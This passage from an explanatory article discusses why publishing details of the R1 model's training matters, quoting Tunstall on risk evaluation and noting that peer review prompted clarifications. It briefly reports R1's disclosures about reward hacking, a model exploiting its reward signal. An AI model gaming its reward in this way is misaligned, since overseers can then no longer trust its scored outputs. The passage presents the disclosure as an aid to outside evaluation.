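Tunstall gives a reason for publishing besides replication. Without a norm of sharing much of the process, he told Scientific American, "it becomes very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not". R1's later disclosures about reward hacking partly support him, because outside evaluators who read them can look for signs of it in the kinds of answers the reward model scored. Tunstall's employer builds open training tools and so benefits from disclosure, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

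Peer review prompted some of these clarifications eight months after R1's release. When a company announces a model in a blog post, no reviewers ask for the missing values.
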